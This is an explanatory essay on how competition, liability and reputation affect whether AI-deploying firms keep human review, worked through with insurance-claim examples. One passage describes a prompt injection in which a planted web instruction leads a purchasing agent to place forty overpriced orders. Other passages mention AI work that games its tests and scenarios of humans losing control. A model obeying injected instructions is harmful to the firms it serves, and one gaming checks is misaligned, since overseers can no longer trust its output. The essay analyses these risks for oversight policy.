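# Competitive pressure and human review at companies that deploy AI

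## Human review of deployed AI and what it costs a firm

Human review means that a person checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and has the power to change it. Insurers, banks, hospitals, retailers and software firms now buy and use AI systems, and each has to decide how much of the output to review. Review takes time and adds to the wage bill, but without it some mistakes get through, and the firm often pays for only part of the damage. Researchers disagree about whether competition pushes firms to review less, and about how much that would matter if it did.

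### Deployers and the AI they use

A deployer is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its work. A developer is the organisation that built the system. If an insurer licenses a language model to read claims, the insurer is the deployer and the laboratory that trained the model is the developer. A software company that runs its own model on its help desk is both.

The deployer chooses which cases go to the system, what the system may do with them and who checks the result. The developer controls the model itself and can change it while the deployer is using it. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide for companies, points out that a provider's update can change behaviour across a customer's whole application without notice. A deployer can therefore base its review policy on an error rate that is no longer accurate.

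Some of these systems are agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Badagi and colleagues describe an agent as a system that receives a goal, breaks it into steps, uses databases and other software, and repeats the process until it meets the goal. An insurer's AI agent might ask a customer for a missing photograph, look up the policy and send the payment.

Estimates of how many firms deploy AI vary considerably by source. The US Census Bureau runs a survey every two weeks, covering about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of December 2026, the share had reached 25.0%, and 28.2% expected to use AI within six months, according to a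 Goldman Sachs summary of the Census data reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

Big firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, against 23.3% for those with one to four. (Comparisons over time need care. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, its questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly AI.)

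Other measures of AI use are much higher. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that this share rose 17 percentage points in a year and was 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains part of the spread by differences in the samples. Ramp's payments index, which stood at 55.9% in September, covers businesses in Ramp's transaction data. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from individual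 respondents, 36% of whom work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

The Census figure is the one to use for the number of American firms using AI, though its weakness is a low response rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of the extra AI questions that the Bureau asked last winter, puts that rate at around 10%. A count weighted by employment is a better guide to the number of workers and customers AI might affect. The same paper reports that this weighting raises that winter's figure from 18% to 32%.

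Most of this use is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three business functions or fewer, and that 66% used it solely to help people with their tasks, without replacing any. In a firm like that, the employee who asked for a draft usually checks it too, and nobody has had to decide on a separate review step. A firm has to make that decision when the system's output will reach a customer or a bank account unless somebody stops it. The Census figures do not show how many firms use agents in this way, because the survey question lists virtual customer-service agents as only one of several examples of AI.

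### Forms of review

A hypothetical home insurer receives 100,000 small claims a year for damage such as leaks and broken windows. An AI system examines the customer's description, the photographs and the policy, decides how urgent the repair is and proposes a payment.

The insurer could have a claims handler approve each case. The handler looks at the photographs and the proposal, then confirms or changes the proposal before anything happens. This is the expensive option, but it is the only one that reliably catches mistakes before the customer does.

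Or the system could settle claims by itself while a supervisor monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The supervisor sees running totals and flagged files, which will show a sudden run of refusals from one town but probably not a single misjudged leak claim.

A third arrangement is to audit a sample afterwards. Each month a small team pulls, say, 2% of the closed claims and works them again from scratch. By then customers have received any wrong answers, and the insurer can fix a mistake only where the damage is reversible. But the audit lets the insurer estimate how often the system errs, which it needs to know before making other decisions.

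Firms can mix these approaches according to what is at stake. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends automating low-risk actions, requiring a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk ones, and adding independent verification for high-risk ones. The insurer might pay automatically for a cracked window, require a handler's approval for a soaked kitchen, and add a separate assessor for a house fire.

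This review is hard to do well because the mistakes are hard to spot. Badagi and colleagues describe wrong answers that came with no crash or error code and that nobody could tell from correct ones by eye. They also warn that an agent can reach the right answer by a faulty method. A claims handler who checks only the final sum would pass that claim, and the same fault would produce a wrong sum on the next one.

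### Forms of loosening

Loosening means any cut in human review. The insurer could stop requiring a handler's approval for a whole class of claims, audit 0.5% of closed files instead of 2%, or raise each handler's quota from ten files an hour to forty. It could also let the system do more without approval, by raising the limit on automatic payments from $300 to $3,000 or by allowing an agent that could only pay claims to refuse them too.

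An outsider would notice if a firm removed a review step, but a higher quota is much harder to see because every file still carries a handler's name. It is also the change most likely to lead to nominal review, which exists on paper while the reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change the result. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight" and propose detecting it by measuring the minutes spent per case, planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find, and tracking how often reviewers override the system. They note that little can be concluded from the approval rate alone. If handlers approve 99% of proposals, the model may be very good, or the handlers may have stopped reading because of fatigue or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer when the evidence should have led to its rejection).

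A firm can also replace the handler with an automated check, which is a test or a second AI system that passes or blocks output without a person. This reduces human review, but the number of errors caught may fall, stay the same or rise.

### The decision rule

Five quantities determine whether a review step is worth having. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, *p* the probability that the AI gets it wrong, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, *L* the harm that an uncaught error does, and *s* the deployer's share of the loss, meaning the fraction of that harm which the firm itself ends up paying for. On average, reviewing a case prevents harm worth p × d × L. The firm gets only its own share of that benefit, so it gains from review when

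c < p × d × s × L

while society as a whole gains when

c < p × d × L.

The two conditions differ only in *s*. When the firm pays for all the harm, *s* equals 1 and its interest is the same as everyone's. As *s* gets smaller, the firm has reason to drop more of the worthwhile review.

Suppose the insurer's system misjudges the urgency of 2% of claims, and each error adds $500 of damage. For example, it might class a live leak as cosmetic, so damp spreads while the repair waits. A handler paid $40 an hour who spends six minutes on each claim costs $4 per claim. If the handler catches 60% of the errors, review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 of harm per claim, so it is worth the $4.

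Now suppose the insurer bears half of the extra damage and its customers bear the rest, so *s* is 0.5. Review then saves the insurer $3 a case but costs it $4, so the insurer drops it. Over 100,000 claims, the insurer gains $100,000 and its customers bear another $300,000 of damage. Review would save the insurer money only if *s* were above two thirds.

Suppose a better model then halves the error rate to 1%. Review now prevents only $3 of harm per case, less than it costs, so dropping it is right for society as a whole. Customers lose $1.50 per case, but the firm gains $2.50, enough to compensate them. To an outsider, this decision looks the same as the earlier one, because the company lets its claims reviewers go in both cases and only the error rate differs. If the other numbers stay the same, review is worth its cost to society when the system errs on more than about 1.3% of claims, but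 worth its cost to the firm only above about 2.7%. Between those rates, the firm drops review that society would be better off keeping.

The other terms move the result just as easily. In the table the insurer bears half the harm throughout.

| Situation | p | d | L | c | Harm prevented per case | Firm's half | Who gains from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2% | 60% | $500 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 | Society, but not the firm |
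| Better model | 1% | 60% | $500 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | Neither |
| Shorter review | 2% | 40% | $500 | $1.50 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Both |
| Nominal review | 2% | 5% | $500 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 | Neither |
| Large claims | 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $4.00 | $60.00 | $30.00 | Both |

The shorter review is less strict, but on these numbers it is better for society, which nets $2.50 a case from it compared with $2 from the full review. The firm also has a reason to keep it. The comparison assumes that reviewers would still catch 40% of the errors in the shorter time, which would have to be tested at a real firm. If they caught only 5%, the firm would do better to drop the review and save the dollar.

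These terms are hard to measure. The cost *c* includes delay as well as wages, since a customer who waits two days for a handler may buy their next policy elsewhere. The catch rate *d* must be a net figure because reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers. The value of *s* can vary within one queue of claims. The insurer loses money when the system overpays a customer, but it may profit when the system wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up. Courts, regulators, insurance policies and departing customers all affect *s*, with liability rules probably having the most direct effect.

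The rule also treats each case as separate, which works better for a queue of unrelated claims than for an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

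They write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. (Their *h* corresponds to p × L. The formula assumes that a reviewer catches everything and that the firm bears all of the harm.) With β at zero the answer is all or nothing, as above: review every action if *h* exceeds *c*, and none otherwise. With β above zero, a firm can do best by reviewing some actions even when *h* is below *c*. If *h* is 0.8 of the review cost and β is 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed, where the simple rule would have left all of them. That is a large swing, and it hangs on a number nobody has: Darapaneni and colleagues state that the parameters "are not estimated anywhere". The direction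 of the effect seems right for agents all the same. A deployer that prices an agent's errors one at a time will undervalue review.

Competition can change a firm's decision only by changing one of the five terms, or the firm's estimate of one. A rival that settles claims in a minute makes every hour a file waits for a handler more expensive, which raises *c*. Pressure on wages and quotas can lower *d*, and rivalry among developers may lower *p*. Customers who can easily leave after a bad experience raise *s*, but *s* is low for a firm with margins so thin that it would go bankrupt before it paid its victims. People who expect competition to remove review mostly have *c* and *s* in mind. Those who trust firms to keep it think *s* is higher than it looks, and those who would drop much of it argue that *p* has fallen or that *d* was never high.

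## The argument that competition pushes firms to drop review

A firm that pays for little of the harm its AI does has reason to cut human review whether or not it has rivals. Proponents of the competition argument think that even a firm that would keep review if it had no rivals will drop it once its competitors do.

### What a faster rival changes

Suppose the home insurer bears 80% of the harm from wrong decisions (*s* = 0.8) and the rest of the example is unchanged. Review prevents $6 of harm per claim, which saves the insurer $4.80. Since review costs $4 per claim, the insurer keeps it.

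Then rivals start to settle claims instantly. The insurer's customers still wait a day for a handler, and 2% of those who claim leave for a faster company. Each customer who leaves would have brought in $60 of future profit, so the wait costs the insurer an average of $1.20 per claim and raises the full cost of review to $5.20. The insurer would now make 40 cents more per claim without review, so it stops reviewing claims.

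Society still gains from the review, because $6 of prevented harm is more than $5.20. The true gain is probably bigger than 80 cents, since the $1.20 is profit that moves from one insurer to another and only the handler's $4 uses anything up. (Waiting also has a cost for customers, which the insurer's lost profit does not measure. If it came to more than $2 a claim on average, dropping the review would be the right decision.)

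The insurer keeps review only if it bears a large enough share of the harm, *s*. The threshold is two thirds without rivals and about 0.87 with faster rivals, so competition changes the decision only when *s* is between those values. An insurer that bears half the harm drops review with or without rivals, and one that bears 95% keeps it in both cases.

Now suppose the market has two identical insurers, each with 100,000 claims a year, and customers who leave one join the other. The table shows one insurer's yearly profit compared with what it would earn if neither used human review.

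| | Other insurer reviews | Other insurer drops review |
|---|---|---|
| This insurer reviews | +$80,000 | −$40,000 |
| This insurer drops review | +$120,000 | $0 |

Each insurer makes $40,000 more by dropping review, whatever the other does. So both drop it, and each forgoes the $80,000 it would have made if both had kept it. Each insurer's customers bear another $120,000 of damage. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A monopolist would have kept review, and so would two insurers under a rule that bound them both.

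### Cheap work and expensive checking

The fullest economic case for worry comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work). They argue that AI makes work cheap to do much faster than it makes work cheap to check. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is, in their model,

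wage × time until an error shows ÷ reviewer's experience.

A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost of verification, because whoever approved the work stays responsible until the outcome is known. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often predict the outcome.

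A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the worker, and it verifies the result when verification costs less than it is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". The verifiable share of deployment, *s_v*, is the fraction of the agents' work that people can afford to verify. It is unrelated to *s*, the deployer's share of the loss.

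They then write the harm from unverified work as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

where *L_a* is the amount of work that agents do, and 1 − *s_v* is the fraction of it that nobody can afford to verify. The remaining symbol, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents do what people intended, so 1 − τ is the extent to which they go astray. X is therefore roughly the amount of work that is both unverified and wrong. Catalini and colleagues call it a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on others) because the work passes its tests and meets its targets while failing at its real purpose.

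Suppose agents do 100,000 tasks, people can verify 90,000 of them, and τ is 0.95. The harm, X, is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 100,000, or 500 tasks. If the firm deploys ten times as many agents and its reviewers can still verify only 90,000 tasks, *s_v* falls to 0.09 and X rises to 45,500, which is 91 times as high.

This measure is crude because it counts a mislabelled photograph the same as a house wrongly declared safe, and it assumes that unverified tasks go wrong as often as the rest. A firm that sent its riskiest cases to reviewers would do better than the equation implies.

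Why would a firm let X grow? In the model it chooses how much to verify by minimising

V + ℓX

where V is its spending on verification and ℓ is the price it pays for each unit of X, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, penalties or lost reputation. (ℓ does the work here that *s* does in the decision rule.) When ℓ is close to zero, the firm gains nothing by verifying, so it spends the minimum, keeps the savings from automation and leaves the harm to others. That is what Catalini and colleagues mean by calling unverified deployment privately rational. They expect firms to keep expert reviewers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

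But the firm in this calculation has no rivals. A monopolist with the same ℓ would choose the same level of verification, so the calculation shows only the effect of a low *s*. Catalini and colleagues discuss competition elsewhere, mostly in words. They argue that each deployer does too little verification because the tools and knowledge it produces also benefit every other deployer. They also expect buyers to have trouble telling verified work from reckless work, so that the cheaper, reckless work displaces the verified work. This second point fits insurance well, because someone choosing a policy cannot see whether a person will read the claim, and an insurer that keeps its handlers may be unable to charge for them.

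### Fewer people able to review

Catalini and colleagues also think automation will reduce the supply of reviewers, through what they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge hard cases by working through easy ones. A trainee claims handler, for example, learns to recognize a live leak from hundreds of routine files, which are the files an insurer automates first.

In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at the total hours of hands-on work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If firms automate half of the hands-on work and add no practice, the stock eventually falls by half. If wages stay the same, the cost of verification doubles. In the decision rule, *c* rises and *d* probably falls, years after firms decide to automate.

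Competition plausibly makes this worse, because a rival can hire the juniors an insurer has paid to train. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the mere expectation of automation discourages both firms and workers from investing in a skill.

The evidence so far is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. That suggests fewer people are starting out, but it cannot show a shortage of competent reviewers, which would take about a decade to appear. The model also includes a remedy, since it counts simulated practice as much as real work, provided somebody pays for the practice.

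### How a cheaper practice spreads

The idea that competition spreads bad conduct is older than AI. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a business owner who is willing to pay to behave well, and to pay more when business is good. When a competitor cuts its costs by hiring children or bribing customs officers, prices fall and so does the owner's income. The owner can then afford less good conduct, so such practices spread even though no one has become greedier.

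Shleifer argues that competition spreads bribes that lower a firm's taxes, because rivals have to match the firm's lower prices. A bribe paid on top of the normal price of a permit raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain to the police. By the same reasoning, competition would spread looser review only where it saves money or wins customers. An insurer whose review more than pays for itself would gain nothing by copying a rival that dropped it.

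Shleifer also thinks that firms with comfortable profits can resist competitive pressure for longer. Protests can persuade Nike to stop using child labour because its name lets it charge more, while an unknown subcontractor that stopped would go out of business. An insurer with wide margins could likewise keep its $5.20 review for years out of pride or conscience. Shleifer doubts that consumers or regulators can do much against competition that cuts costs. He still favours competition, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for good conduct. His evidence consists of five examples, and he does not test whether firms with more rivals behave worse.

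Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an early version of this argument as applied to AI. In a story he labels hypothetical, people at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks to save effort. They then give AI systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. This is a selection argument, so it does not depend on what managers intend. Firms differ in how much they check, those that check less grow faster, and others copy them.

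A firm might plausibly drop a check because it has produced no corrections, but that record is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly passes a fire-damaged house as safe once in 10,000 files, at a cost of $500,000. It would have about a 61% chance of processing 5,000 files without making this mistake. Removing the check would then look sensible, even though a reviewer who catches 60% of these errors prevents an average of $30 of harm per file and each review costs $4. By contrast, if the system made errors on 2% of the insurer's ordinary claims, a handler who went months without correcting anything would almost certainly have stopped reading the claims.

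Kulveit and colleagues make the same claim as part of a much larger argument. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand control to AI, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. They then argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people to work, buy and pay taxes. As that need shrinks, people lose influence, and companies that have grown rich on AI use their wealth to shape laws and opinion in favour of more AI. They conclude that humans could permanently lose control without any sudden AI takeover.

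Most of this argument extends well beyond an insurer's claims desk, and the later steps could be wrong even if the first is right. Firms might drop most of their reviewers while voters and governments kept their power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues infer the first step from the speed and quality they expect of future AI systems, and do not measure how much business a firm loses by keeping oversight.

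### Firms that see the harm coming

Foreseeing the joint harm may not stop firms from dropping review. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which every firm foresees the joint harm from layoffs and goes ahead with them anyway. The model is about layoffs rather than review, but its firms face the same problem as the insurers in the two-insurer table.

Workers in the model spend part of their wages on the products of the industry that employs them. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving, but the lost sales are spread evenly over all N firms in the industry, so the firm takes into account only 1/N of the lost sales it causes.

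Suppose AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, so automating the task saves 70% of a wage, minus an integration cost. That cost rises as the firm moves on to harder tasks, reaching a full wage for the hardest. Suppose also that displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task then removes sales worth 35% of a wage. Under these assumptions, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks. With two firms, each automates about 53%, and with seven, each automates 65%. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70%, twice the rate that would be best for the firms themselves.

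The firms also earn less as a result. With seven firms, automation adds about 1.6% of the original wage bill to each firm's profits, compared with 6.1% if they had all stopped at 35%.

Talks among the firms do not help, because each firm does best by automating at the higher rate whatever the others do. An agreement among some of the firms narrows the gap but does not close it. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task removes it. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because every firm expects to take customers from the others, but all of them expand at once and the gains cancel out. They call this a Red Queen effect. The gains from instant claims settlement could also cancel out, since it wins customers only while some competitors are slower.

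This applies to review only to the extent that firms share the harm. Insurers all depend on public trust in automated claims decisions, so one insurer's scandal could damage all of them, and in a market with many insurers each has little reason to protect that trust. But most of the harm from a misjudged leak falls on the insurer that made the mistake and on its customer, and 1/N does not apply to that harm. The model therefore supports the argument for only part of the harm, probably a small part.

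### Whether speed wins customers

The insurer dropped review because it was losing 2% of its claimants. At $60 each, losing about 1.3% would leave it indifferent between keeping review and dropping it. Catalini and colleagues, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues all treat the pressure to move fast as strong, but none measures how many customers leave because of a wait.

The competitive pressure to drop human review must vary a great deal between businesses. A shopper who gets no reply from a website's chat window can be on another site within a minute, but a homeowner usually learns how quickly an insurer settles claims only after buying the policy and making a claim. The insurer can also avoid much of the delay by paying small claims at once, having a handler review them the next day, and requiring advance review only for refusals. It would fail to recover some overpayments, but few customers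 would have to wait.

Price pressure may be weaker still. If one policyholder in ten makes a claim each year, a $4 review of each claim adds an average of 40 cents to the annual cost of a policy, which is too little for most people to change insurer. The pressure should be greatest where review makes up a large part of the price, as with a service that sells single answers for a few cents.

The argument also faces a theoretical objection from *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), which shows that fiercer competition can leave firms' ethical choices unchanged. When customers switch more readily, a scrupulous firm loses more of them, but fierce competition also lowers prices and margins, so the firm loses less profit on each one. If 4% of the insurer's claimants left instead of 2%, but each was worth $30 instead of $60, the wait would still cost $1.20 a claim. Dewatripont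 and Tirole prove that the two effects cancel exactly if prices are free to move, the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output, and owners care about the harm they do in proportion to how much they sell.

The result does not hold where a regulator sets the price, because the margin stays at $60 and faster rivals take more customers. It also does not hold for a conscientious firm that barely breaks even, because that firm has no margin to give up. More competition therefore does not always lead to less review, but the risk that it will is highest for firms with rigid prices or almost no profit.

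### Whether errors stay hidden

Mistakes must also stay hidden long enough for firms to profit from ignoring them. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of code that passes every test but contains a security hole, and of a trading agent whose steady returns hide a growing risk of ruin. They also cite Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. That case fits less well because Zillow itself owned the overvalued homes, so it had every reason to look for the mistake. It shows that a firm can badly misjudge *p*, which is different from passing harm on to others.

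In the insurer's case, the argument is much stronger for wrongly refused claims than for mistakes like classing an active leak as cosmetic. The customer with the leak will probably call within weeks, but if a customer accepts a wrong refusal, nobody may ever find out.

Shleifer doubts that late discovery is enough. He points out that companies that reported honest earnings during the technology bubble might not have survived as independent firms until investors learned that others had misreported theirs. An insurer that keeps its handlers could face the same problem if its rivals' mistakes took five years to surface. If the mistakes surface within weeks, the damage to its rivals' reputations may come in time to save the insurer.

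### Whether checking must stay expensive

Catalini and colleagues describe verification as limited by human biology, but they also list ways to make it easier. Better logs and monitoring reveal errors sooner. For some tasks, such as mathematical proof, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. They are sceptical of using one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors.

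One part of Catalini and colleagues' case for rising costs is weak. They suggest that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience, which would make the most experienced reviewers the most expensive per task. Under their formula, a loss of experience would then lower the cost of verification, but the Missing Junior Loop requires that cost to rise. Both claims can hold if experts become expensive because there are fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues mention this possibility but do not work out how wages would respond.

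Not all review has to grow with the amount of work, either. To estimate an error rate of around 2% to within half a percentage point, the insurer needs to recheck about 3,000 files, whether it handles 100,000 claims a year or ten million. At $4 a file, that costs $12,000. The sample will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 claims, but an insurer that sees the error rate rise can fix the system for all claimants.

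However, reviewers' attention may get more expensive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Someone who finds one error in a thousand files has little reason to read the next file closely. By that stage *p* has also fallen, so the review that the firm gives up was no longer preventing much harm, unless the remaining errors are very large.

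## The argument that firms' own interests preserve review

Customers leave an insurer that keeps them waiting, but they also leave one that refuses valid claims or mistakes an active leak for an old stain. An insurer that drops human review saves its claims handlers' wages this year but risks losing business in later years. People who trust firms to keep review think the future business is usually worth more than the wages.

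### How a reputation pays for quality

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. In their model, customers cannot judge the product before they buy it, and managers care only about money. A firm can therefore sell shoddy goods at full price, but only once, because every customer then hears about it and stops buying.

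Klein and Leffler show that a firm whose price only just covers its costs will always cheat, since it loses no profit by giving up future sales. To stay honest, a firm needs a premium, a price above the cost of good quality. The value today of all its future premiums must be greater than what it would gain by cheating.

Suppose a large home insurer handles 750,000 claims a year and spends $4 reviewing each one, or $3 million in total. Because customers trust its decisions, it can charge them $2 million a year more than its costs, including review. (If one policyholder in ten makes a claim each year, that is about 27 cents per policy.) At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $20 million today.

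If failures were sure to come to light within the year, dropping review would save the insurer $3 million and cost it $20 million, so it would keep review. If the chance of exposure were only 10% a year, the expected annual loss would be $2 million, less than the $3 million saved, so the insurer would cut review. It would then collect both the premium and the saving, or $5 million a year, until it was exposed. Allowing for the risk of exposure, that income is worth $25 million today, compared with $20 million for keeping review. On these numbers, the insurer keeps review only if the yearly chance of exposure is above 15%.

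Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derives the premium that keeps a firm honest. The working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives it as

premium = r × (cost of good quality − cost of the lowest quality)

where *r* is the interest rate over the time customers take to learn the truth. For the insurer, that is 10% of $3 million, or $300,000 a year. If customers have only some chance of learning the truth each year, the formula divides *r* by that chance. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may be unable to judge even after they own the product.

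| When failures come to light | Yearly premium needed | Insurer with a $2 million premium |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly, within a year | $0.3 million | Keeps review |
| Certainly, after five years | $1.8 million | Keeps review |
| Certainly, after six years | $2.3 million | Cuts review |
| 50% chance each year | $0.6 million | Keeps review |
| 10% chance each year | $3.0 million | Cuts review |

A delay of a few years does little damage as long as discovery is certain. This calculation assumes that an honest insurer can stay in business while it waits, which Shleifer doubted. Delay also harms customers. Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) shows that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower quality than fully informed customers would get.

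A legal minimum can help reputation preserve review, because it limits how much a firm can save by "milking" its good name, as Shapiro puts it. If the law made the insurer keep two thirds of its review, cutting the rest would save only $1 million a year. The $2 million premium would then be enough to deter that cut, even if the chance of exposure were only 10%.

### Why rivals may leave the premium alone

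Klein and Leffler think competition need not destroy the premium, because customers would distrust a rival that offered the same policy for less. If customers know what good quality costs, they can see that a firm charging barely more than that has little to lose by cheating. Rivals compete instead by spending on advertising and other assets that would be worthless after a scandal. This spending uses up the industry's excess profit, but each firm still has a lot to lose. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell good quality at the price of poor quality until it has proved itself, and its later premiums only repay that early loss.

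Few people know what it costs to handle an insurance claim properly, so this defence is weaker for the insurer than for a hamburger chain. Faster rivals also make it harder to keep review, even if the premium stays the same. In the earlier example, lost customers raised the full cost of a review from $4 to $5.20. At that cost, dropping review would be worth $3.9 million a year to this insurer, and the chance of exposure needed to deter the insurer would rise from 15% to 19.5%.

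Lost reputation counts towards *s*, the deployer's share of the loss, and can push it above 1. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $500 claim might lose far more than $500 in business if the story spreads. It would then have reason to do more review than is worthwhile for society. The argument from competition usually relies on *s* being well below 1, so its strength depends on how often failures become known and whose customers they affect.

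### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm sold them a product and tell one another at once when it fails. Where customers cannot tell firms apart, a failure damages the whole industry's reputation, and each firm has reason to let quality slip. If news travels slowly or people forget, a higher price premium is needed to keep firms from cutting quality. Large firms have some advantage because a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to use the same company and compare experiences.

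If an insurer misjudges a leak and a homeowner's kitchen floods, the homeowner knows which company to blame and can switch to another. The downstairs neighbour whose ceiling collapses may never have bought a policy from that insurer, and so cannot respond by switching.

Evidence from financial regulation suggests that this difference matters a lot. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) studied 40 cases between 2001 and early 2011 in which the UK's financial regulator or the London Stock Exchange penalised a listed company or its subsidiary. The authorities generally announced nothing until they had completed the investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. Armour and colleagues measured the fall in the company's market value, subtracted fines and compensation, and treated the remainder as lost reputation.

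In the 26 cases where the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products, the reputational loss averaged 2.31% of its market value. In the 14 cases where it had harmed third parties, for example through weak controls on money laundering, there was no significant reputational loss. Fines were larger on average in the third-party cases, so they do not explain the difference. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine.

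The sample is small and mostly financial companies, and none of the cases involves dropping human review of AI, but it is the best evidence here of how much the victim's identity matters. A bank whose AI recommends unsuitable investments to its customers can expect to lose business, while one whose AI misses a money launderer's transfers may lose little beyond the fine. The same economists concluded on VoxEU that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. Courts can also raise *s* in such cases by making the deployer pay.

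Companies' warnings about AI show a similar divide. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that built or deployed the systems. These companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to things like the news media, democracy and the distribution of power.

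In one case of undisclosed harm, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not listed that type of risk in its securities filings before the incident and did not add it afterwards. These filings cover what a company expects to matter to investors, so a company could review a risk carefully without listing it. But the pattern is what one would expect if firms focus most on harms that will cost them money.

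Allmendinger and colleagues also found that the companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Exposure therefore depends mostly on victims, journalists and other outsiders, who are much more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a slightly higher rate of wrongly refused claims.

*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures by language models in use, offers limited evidence that concern for reputation keeps deployers careful. Damage to reputation was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of the incidents, but because the collection includes only documented failures, this figure cannot show how often a failure damages a deployer's reputation. Only about a fifth of the incidents that damaged a reputation had severe consequences, including those involving chatbots at the parcel company DPD and at a Chevrolet dealership. In many of the severe cases, the deployer took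 the system offline.

### Control without approving every case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that controlling AI is in a firm's own interest. They predict that controlling AI systems will make up a growing share of people's work. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

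The argument that firms will keep human review out of self-interest must be right for errors such as overpaid claims, which cost an insurer money even if no customer notices. As the argument would predict, some firms have restored staff after AI failures, and surveys have found declining willingness to let AI skip approval.

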